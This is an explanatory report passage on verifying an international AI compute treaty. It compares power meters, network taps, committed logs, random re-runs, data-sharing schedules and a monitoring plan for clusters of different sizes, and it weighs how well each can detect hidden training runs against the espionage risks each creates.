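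| Camera | Deliveries, repairs and staffing | New types of chip and the guards' routines |
| Quarterly declaration | Chip count, serial numbers, division of chip-hours, and the FLOP of each large run | The date and size of the next large run |

A quarterly declaration can reveal more than a sensor. The specimen declaration gives the exact FLOP of both large runs and the start date of the next, 12 May, which no power reading could show. But its figures cover 90 days at a time, and the state knows exactly what it has disclosed. A meter that takes two readings a second produces 15.5 million readings in the same period, and the state can't know what an analyst will find in them.

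### Secrets in a shared building

The same cluster may serve ordinary customers, a company's research and a defence ministry. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, lists what a monitor could learn there while checking a training limit, including how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are, and which buildings do national-security work. He also warns that a monitor could learn how a leading laboratory organises training, its most valuable industrial process.

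Companies would have more reason to guard their methods under a treaty than they do now, because a company with worse methods could no longer compensate by buying more chips. Every company would have the same FLOP to work with, so better methods would be the main advantage left. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a competitor that copied a year of improvements would need only a third as much FLOP for the same result. A power meter probably couldn't reveal such methods, but a network tap might. The MIRI draft would restrict research into new methods, but existing secrets would keep their value.

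For an army or an intelligence service, even the timing of its computing can be secret. If a defence ministry used AI to plan operations, a jump in its computing at 3 a.m. could warn a rival that an operation was about to begin. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime. A government may therefore refuse access even if it has nothing forbidden to hide.

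A live feed could also reveal a different kind of secret, the pace of a national AI programme. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that arms control was built to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability, and that the United States and China are competing over industrial inputs such as computing, chip factories, talent and energy. If that is right, a feed from every large cluster would give a rival a running measure of the country's industrial strength. The leading country would lose the most. Daley concedes that if a large enough lead in AI gave lasting and decisive power, the leader would have no incentive to accept monitoring that warned its rivals.

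### Targets and foreign equipment

Data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to impose costs on a rival, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The chip register already gives their locations, but a live feed would also show which building was doing the most important work that week and, after a strike or cyberattack, whether the chips had stopped. An attacker could also use the feed to time an attack to destroy as much unfinished work as possible. MIRI's draft agreement relies on declared clusters being easy to disable, but a defence ministry would see that as a reason not to sign.

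The host also has to consider what else the equipment could do. A coil clamped around a cable can't switch anything off, but its housing could hide a microphone or a radio, and a live feed requires a permanent line out of a building that might otherwise have no outside connection. Mechanisms inside the chips are more worrying because some could disable the chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any monitoring device that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

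Inspectors can't examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a country that buys chips with built-in monitoring has to trust the manufacturer. Harack and colleagues consider external monitoring devices easier to accept because they do a narrow job and both sides could make them together using older, simpler manufacturing processes.

### Domestic law and unequal burdens

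Data centres hold information that their owners may have no right to share. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues includes rules for supervised access to training data that are meant to protect personal and health information, classified data, trade secrets and bank records covered by secrecy laws. A network tap could collect any of these. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and a government could argue that this rule also covers a treaty body's enforcement staff.

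Private property raises a separate problem, because owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation. They also point to the 1998 law that binds American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids anyone to send samples from American sites to foreign laboratories. Legislators might limit a compute treaty in similar ways, and the equivalent of the sample ban would be a law that kept all sensor readings in the country.

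The draft also treats states unequally. Washington and Beijing would both receive readings from a country such as France or India, but that country would have no right to see theirs. The executive council may invite other states of its choosing to its discussions and show them sensitive information. In the nuclear-test network, by contrast, every member gets all the data. Even equal access would favour the strongest states, because they have the satellites, spies and analysts to combine a feed with other evidence. The United States and China could also veto action against themselves, while a weaker state that cut off its feed could face sanctions.

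### Three inspections or seven

Daley begins with a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases, but they might also spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific calculations. Other points also remained open, including the inspection procedures. The treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where checking would have required inspections.

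He argues that AI monitoring would cause a similar dispute and that each attempt to settle it could make it worse:

1. A state fears espionage, so it limits the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the treaty at home use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

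AI would make it faster to extract secrets from monitoring data, because programs that can find a hidden training run can also find other sensitive information. Even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if an analyst combined the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. A rival could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better programs. A cautious state would therefore judge each reading by the most that anyone might ever learn from it. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement less likely.

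His example of step 3 is the debate over whether a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it worked depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state, while supporters stressed how difficult the method was and the risk of being caught.

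Both sides of such an argument could accurately cite the simulations of the building meter. An opponent of a compute treaty could point out that the best disguise often hid training from a single five-minute observation. A supporter could reply that the meter still caught most of those runs within a day, and that in small tests the disguise made training much more expensive.

### Why better analysis need not reveal more

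The best reply to Daley is the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on a message can increase the information it carries about its source. A device that sends one yes-or-no verdict an hour sends 24 bits a day, while sending a score for each chip on a site of 100,000 chips every five seconds would take about 55 billion. A future AI system might discover something unexpected in the scores, but it could learn at most 24 bits a day from the verdicts. The monitoring program inside the building can get better at detection without sending any more data that could be used for spying.

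Stronger monitoring can also make agreement easier. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. They also note that a state reveals nothing new by sharing what foreign intelligence agencies already know. That probably covers the locations of the largest data centres, but not what the chips are doing.

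The reply covers only the official channel, so the host still has to be sure that the device sends nothing else, such as data hidden in its digital signatures. A single bit can also be valuable to someone who already knows a great deal. And when a verdict is positive, inspectors will want to enter the building, where they can learn far more than the device sent. The reply therefore answers the fear that better analysis will turn a very short message into a spying tool, but it doesn't help a government asked to stream raw readings.

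Daley doesn't reject continuous monitoring. He argues that detecting a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning, so he wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenges. He also wants what he calls filterability, meaning that the host can verify what a device collected, what the treaty body kept and what it passed on, without having to trust inspectors to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

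### Ways to keep the readings at home

Negotiators could limit the data that crosses the border in several ways. The table shows roughly how much each would add to a live feed's detection time.

| Measure | What leaves the country | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on site | Alarms, status messages and hashes | Seconds to minutes |
| Delayed release | Hashes at once, readings later | The agreed period, such as 30 days |
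| Storage under joint seal | Status messages, until both sides open the store | Up to 91 days if they open it quarterly |
| Relay through a national authority | Whatever the authority forwards | Hours or days, or no limit if it refuses |
| Lighter rules for sensitive sites | Chip counts or totals | Up to the interval between counts |
| Data centre trusted by both sides | Encrypted records, to a neutral country | Probably days or weeks |

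The treaty body already has a practical reason to process readings on site, since raw readings are too bulky to send. Doing so adds almost no delay, but it reduces confidence somewhat because the treaty body has to rely on a program without seeing the readings behind its results. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides review the program before it runs and then run it with confidential computing, a feature of chips such as the H100 that shields data from everyone, including the machine's owner, during a calculation.

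If a program's result is unclear, the two sides could call in a human assessor, who would examine the records in a guarded building and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". The signal could be as simple as a flag visible from outside. Because the assessor would remember the records, they might have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for some years. In the most extreme version, assessors would live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

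**Delayed release.** Some secrets lose value with time, such as the schedule of a training run once the company has released the model. The cluster could therefore send hashes of its readings immediately, so that nobody could alter the readings later without detection, and release the readings after an agreed delay. The treaty body would keep almost all the confidence that a live feed gives but lose the chance to stop short runs. With a 30-day delay, the first readings from a run of 10^24 FLOP would arrive before the run ended only if the cluster had at most about 390 H100s. Under a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that limit would rise to about 190,000 H100s, so the delay suits a high cap much better than the draft's low one.

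Storage under joint seal keeps the readings in the host country, in a store that neither side can open alone. Confidence in the readings is high when both sides open it, but the host can refuse access, as Iran did with its camera recordings after 2021. A treaty could reduce that risk by treating a refusal as a violation. It could also let either side demand an opening at any time, which would cut the delay to the time needed to reach the site. But the other side would need some reason to demand one, so the store works better if a device beside it also sends alarms.

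**Relay through a national authority.** A ministry would receive the readings first, check them for secrets and forward them. If the instrument signs each message, the ministry can delay or block a message but can't change it undetected. Even a short delay matters on large clusters. A team sent to the specimen cluster after a live alarm would barely arrive before a run of 10^24 FLOP ended, so a one-day review would make it far too late. On a cluster of 1,000 chips, where the run would last 12 days, the same review would do little harm. The treaty would also need a deadline after which a missing message counts as an alarm.

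Confidence would fall much further if the ministry analysed the readings itself and reported only its conclusions. Harack and colleagues call this kind of arrangement indirect verification and compare it to civil aviation, where an international body checks whether states have put common standards into their own laws. It works when a government wants to catch its own companies breaking the rules, but offers little protection against a government's own secret project.

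The MIRI draft already adjusts some protections to sensitivity. For example, how a site logs inspectors' access to training data depends on how sensitive the data is. The treaty body could also accept less intrusive monitoring of the chips at a military cluster, unless the United States or China objected.

A state could put a forbidden training run in the building with the lightest rules, so the exemption would need a size limit. If inspectors only counted the chips there every quarter, the limit would have to be about 130 H100s to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, the same as with quarterly declarations. If the connections between chips were slow enough to make training 100 times less efficient, the limit could rise to about 13,000. Both limits would have to be ten times lower to enforce the draft's ban on retraining existing models.

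States can also move their secrets away from the chips that inspectors need to see. The draft asks them to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers, and Harack and colleagues advise against putting AI data centres beside sensitive military equipment. Separating them in this way would not slow detection.

Where a data centre's location is secret, Harack and colleagues suggest putting it inside a shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container at a joint facility, seal it and start its sensors. The army could then take it anywhere, and would route the container's signals through the army's own network to hide the location. If the signals stopped for longer than an agreed time, the army would have to bring the container back for inspection. The two sides might allow only inference in such containers and keep training in large, known buildings.

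The idea is speculative. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's position from when its sensors registered the shock. Engineers also couldn't repair broken chips without returning the container to the joint facility.

The most ambitious proposal from Harack and colleagues is a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a third country. The monitored cluster would produce a stream of cryptographic commitments (short codes such as hashes) covering its code, data and results. Its owner would later send the full records, encrypted, to the neutral centre, where a program would check that they matched the codes. The other side's tests would then run on the records. Both governments would learn only whether the records passed, and neither would see the other's records or tests. The centre would then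 delete the records.

These tests could give more confidence than any power sensor because they would examine the actual code and data, and so could distinguish an approved run from a banned one, which a meter can't do. But the cluster would first have to produce trustworthy codes, through security features in the chips or new devices on the network. The checks would also come after the event. If the centre had no outside connection, as Harack and colleagues suggest for the most secret work, someone would have to carry the records to it, so a 28-hour run would probably be over before the tests began.

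Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The centre would hold both countries' secrets, making it an attractive target for intelligence services. Each side might therefore insist on the right to wipe or destroy the centre's computers without asking the other, which would let either side end the checks at any moment.

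## Designs that use declarations and sensor data together

Sensor readings are hard to interpret without a declaration. A building's power meter can detect the pulsing load of a training run, but it can't show whether inspectors approved the run. Declarations alone are also unreliable, because a careful operator can falsify them so that every total agrees. A treaty body that has both can look for mismatches, such as a pulsing load on a day when the operator declared only inference.

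Declared idle hours are the easiest to check this way, and busy hours are much harder. The idle hours in the specimen declaration could hide nearly eight banned runs, but a chip can't train a model at idle power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an idle NVIDIA A100 drew only 63 to 96 watts, so a meter could confirm most of those hours.

### What a power total can rule out

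To check a meter's energy reading against the treaty's limit on operations, the treaty body needs to know how much energy each operation used. On the A100, 16-bit arithmetic took between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. The same energy total could therefore come from twice as many operations in one case as in another.

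Kimpson and colleagues calculated the maximum amount of hidden computing consistent with a given power total. They expressed it as a share of what the machine could do at top speed in its declared number format. The last column below applies their shares to 10,000 H100s, assuming that H100s behave like A100s.

| What the treaty body knows or assumes | Hidden computing it can't rule out | Time to hide 10^24 FLOP |
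|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 24 hours |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 3.4 days |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as a typical language model | 0.071 | 16 days |
| Also that the chips are never cold | 0.059 | 20 days |

The share can exceed 1 because hidden work might use lower-precision numbers, which the chip processes faster. These are worst-case limits. In a real test, the researchers hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The bottom two rows depend on assumptions about the cheat that a treaty body couldn't check.

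Re-running the declared work makes the biggest practical difference, but only if the treaty body also knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. No method of observing it is ready to use. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

### Recording the permitted work first

The pattern of the current contains more information than total energy. A program that learns from labelled examples, like Gargiulo and Kulp's, requires the treaty body to guess how operators might disguise training, and it has to work on chips that were not in its examples. Kimpson tested an alternative called the signature check. Inspectors record only the declared work, on the operator's own chips, and the monitor flags anything that looks different.

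Kimpson attached a current probe to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and made 62 recordings totalling 23.4 hours. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Other recordings contained ordinary training, disguised training and non-AI work. Kimpson fitted the monitor only to declared work and used separate recordings of declared work to set its alarm threshold.

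The monitor is an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the recordings at random. Unusual five-second stretches of current take fewer splits to separate from the rest than typical ones, so they get higher scores.

On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 bursts of hidden training that the recordings captured in full, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 bursts that began when an alarm was already on.

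A program fitted to labelled examples from the same chip also detected every burst, but it raised three false alarms in half an hour of declared inference, while the signature check raised none. Two ready-made programs published by Gargiulo and Kulp did worse. One labelled all the declared prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. Kimpson found nothing in either program that would have let a treaty body predict which error it would make.

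An alarm from the signature check means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor also flagged a run that calculated updates to a model but discarded them all. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

The experiment was much simpler than a working data centre. It used one chip and one model, whereas a commercial operator might serve dozens of models. The operator in the tests didn't adapt its disguises to the monitor. A faulty reference recording can also make the check ineffective without any warning.

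### Committed logs and random re-runs

The signature check can show that the chips did the declared kind of work, but not that each log entry is true. Regular commitments stop the operator from rewriting the log before inspectors sample it, and re-running the work can expose a false entry.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work for inference:

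1. A network tap at the edge of a group of chips copies everything that goes in or out, and calculates a hash of each short stretch of traffic.
2. The hashes go to the treaty body through an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can check that nothing else left the building.
3. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which job produced which hashes.
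4. The treaty body picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator takes the matching data to isolated computers in the same building. Each side has its own computer there, and both check the data against the hashes.
6. Each computer re-runs the job from its inputs. The machine doing the heavy calculation never receives the operator's claimed result, so it can't fake a match.
7. The computers compare their findings, and a short agreed result leaves the building.

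If the re-run gives a different result, the two sides investigate whether the entry was false or there was a technical fault. They also investigate when their computers disagree, and in that case no result leaves the building.

*SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking scientists' claims about the models they have trained, uses a similar procedure for training. The scientist divides the run into segments, saves the model at the start and end of each one, and publishes a hash that covers all the saved copies. After the hash is published, a random draw decides which segments to check. The checker starts from a saved copy, repeats the segment, and measures how far the result is from the saved end copy, relative to how far the model moved during the segment. The comparison allows for small differences because AI chips don't always give identical answers. The scientist can delete the segments that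 weren't drawn, which keeps storage manageable.

The number of samples depends on the share of entries that are false. If that share is f, the chance that n random samples all miss is (1 − f)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, the treaty body needs:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f), or roughly 3 ÷ f

The next table assumes that each entry covers one eight-chip server, and that the treaty body re-runs the samples on one similar server.

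| Share of false entries | Samples | Re-running time, hour-long entries | Re-running time, minute-long entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 hours | 29 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 2.5 days | 1 hour |
| 1.3% (10^24 FLOP on the specimen cluster) | 232 | 10 days | 4 hours |
| 0.13% (10^23 FLOP on the same cluster) | 2,330 | 97 days | 39 hours |

Shorter entries reduce the amount of re-running because the number of samples stays the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which checking a single hash for a month of traffic would take a month of re-running. Minute-long entries would produce 162 million hashes a quarter on the specimen cluster, but at 32 bytes each they would take only about 5 GB. Training needs longer entries because the operator has to save the whole model at the start of each one.

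These figures hold only if a re-run always exposes a false entry. If it did so only half the time, the treaty body would need twice as many samples. Even if the outputs match, a server that could have produced an hour's declared answers in 40 minutes leaves 20 minutes to explain. The treaty body also needs to know that no traffic bypassed the taps, which requires cameras, seals and cabling inspections.

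### Schedules between quarterly and live

The treaty body could receive this evidence on several schedules between a quarterly return and a continuous stream of readings.

| Schedule | What the treaty body receives | Longest wait for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | All the readings, at each inspection | Time between inspections |
| Event report | A notice when a listed event happens | Deadline for the notice |
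| Daily summary | A few totals and a hash of the day's readings | 24 hours |
| Live alarm with stored raw data | An alarm, then recordings on request | Minutes |

A sealed log is enough when the treaty body wants to deter violations and can accept learning of them afterwards. Inspectors can read the log and draw their samples on the same visit.

Event reports suit chip movements better than training runs, which a cheating operator won't report. A device can trigger some of the reports, for example when a seal breaks or a server passes a doorway sensor. Reporting channels take time to set up even when the parties are cooperating. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the US-China incident channel announced in September was still not operating in mid-November 2026 and that senior officials were mostly contacting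 each other directly.

A daily summary might give the chip-hours at idle and busy power, the hours in which the meter detected a training rhythm, the number of alarms and the condition of the seals. It would hide the hour-by-hour pattern that worries governments, but the information could arrive up to a day late. If a visiting team takes 25 hours to arrive, daily summaries would let it interrupt a 10^24 FLOP run on clusters of up to about 5,700 H100s, about half the maximum cluster size with live alarms.

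If a design sends alarms live but stores the raw data, the treaty body learns of a mismatch within minutes but receives no readings until it asks for them. It can then request the recordings from around the time of the alarm and choose log entries from those hours to re-run. This should resolve most false alarms without a visit.

### Six layers, and when they could be ready

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers and argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built. Combining the layers guards against a failure in any one. The designs described here rely mainly on network taps and physical sensors.

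| Layer | Use in a combined design | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy logs of their own work | Years away, and owners may have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Record and hash traffic for later re-running | Pilots under way, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, with re-running | Compare total activity with the declared work | Meters exist, but the treaty body lacks tested detectors and trusted computers |
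| Whistleblowers | Expose false entries and hidden sites | Could start now |
| Interviews | Test the operator's account | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Find undeclared clusters | Governments can use it without a treaty |

Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research progresses substantially. They also analyze only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of chips working for several months. A banned 10^24 FLOP run uses only about a tenth of the computation that 2,000 chips can do in two months. Small violations can fall within the error margins of physical sensors, so a treaty with limits as low as the draft's needs more precise methods than Baker and colleagues set out to find.

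In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods needed years of research. A secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work could take less than two years to design and test, and engineers could then add it to existing chips. Re-running declared work requires a computing site that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". To avoid this, the system overview proposes giving each side its own computer. Its target is equipment that installers could assemble from existing parts within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet that target.

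Interest grew in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded with proposals for speeding up the work. It found no verification technology mature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side. It recommended:

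- a consortium, led jointly by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to fund and test prototypes
- shared test clusters, since a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million
- prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as identifying workloads from sensor data
- a pilot data centre in which every part is verifiable
- research programmes at the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation
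- better intelligence on other countries' computing, in case governments need an agreement before the technology is ready.

The most useful of these for a treaty may be a larger contest that IFP proposes alongside the simple prizes. Teams would receive real clusters of less than one megawatt, make mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken one. This would give treaty planners evidence they lack about whether violations can be hidden or proved.

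Engineers have started smaller tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the British hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. A start-up, Lucid Computing, is testing monitoring equipment on two eight-chip H100 servers. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, an independent institute decides how to attack the equipment without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and will publish the results even if the equipment fails. One claim to test is that a cluster ran only inference during a reporting period. The servers contain 16 chips in total, so success would not show whether the methods work on thousands.

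### An allocation for three clusters

This allocation assumes the draft's limits of 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 for retraining old ones. Every cluster is subject to quarterly declarations, advance reporting of runs above 10^22 FLOP, and a committed log. Monitoring differs by cluster because the largest could finish a banned run a thousand times faster than the smallest.

| | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
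|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a banned retraining at full speed | 12 days | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| Chips with fast links for training | All 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Other chips | None | Groups of 128 with slow links between them | Groups of 128 with slow links between them |
| Power meters | One | About 75 | About 770 |
| What leaves the site | Daily summary and hashes | Live alarms and hashes | Live alarms and hashes |
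| Re-runs each quarter | 22 | 2,330 | 23,300 |
| Inspectors | Quarterly visit | Team on call | Staff on site |

A cluster of 100 H100s costs about $3 million at $30,000 a chip. One per cent of that would pay for a meter and perhaps a few visits, but not for permanent staff. A daily summary is fast enough, since even a challenge inspection that took seven days to begin would start before a 12-day retraining ended. Meter readings can't distinguish a forbidden run from a small lawful one, but the whole cluster needs 28 hours to perform 10^22 FLOP. If a continuous training rhythm lasts longer than that and no report is on file, inspectors have a reason to visit.

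Inspectors also re-run log entries because the operator might split the run into shorter pieces. A banned retraining would use 13 per cent of the quarter's chip-hours, so re-running 22 sampled entries would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. With hour-long entries, this would take about a day on an eight-chip server that inspectors could carry between small sites.

The specimen cluster of 10,000 H100s does little training, so its operator doesn't need fast links between all the chips. Keeping 500 chips for training would lengthen Run A from about six days to twelve and a half, but a banned retraining on those chips would take 56 hours, and a visiting team could arrive in 25 hours.

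The other 9,500 chips would work in groups of 128, each with its own meter, similar to Scher and Thiergart's proposal for limiting connections. The operator would declare that these groups never train. This would make the readings much easier to interpret, because any training rhythm would contradict the declaration. A banned retraining inside one group would take nine days. At the simulated rate of one false alarm per meter every 1,000 days, the 75 meters together would raise a false alarm about every 13 days.

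The meters should send live alarms, because if a new method let the groups train together at 10 per cent efficiency, they could finish a banned retraining in 29 hours. A daily summary would be enough if the slow links completely prevented the groups from training together.

The owner of a cluster of 100,000 H100s loses little by keeping 99,000 of them in small groups, because no lawful run under the draft exceeds 10^24 FLOP, and 1,000 chips could complete that in 12 days. At the same 10 per cent efficiency, however, those groups could finish a banned retraining in 2.8 hours. Only inspectors on site, who could respond in about an hour and a half, would be fast enough. Stationing them there would also save travel, because about 770 meters would together raise a false alarm roughly every 31 hours.

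The worst danger is that the operator restores the fast links, because the full cluster could then retrain a model in 17 minutes, too quickly for any power-based alarm to leave time to react. But rewiring tens of thousands of chips should take days and involve many people, so cameras and seals on the network cabinets could give earlier warning than power meters. If each entry covered a minute, the 23,300 re-runs would take one eight-chip server about 16 days a quarter.

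Much of the physical part of this plan could begin soon. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras and seals now, and limiting the links should need little new technology. The live alarms and re-runs still have to be shown to work in pilots. Until then, monitoring at the largest site would depend on inspectors and slow links.
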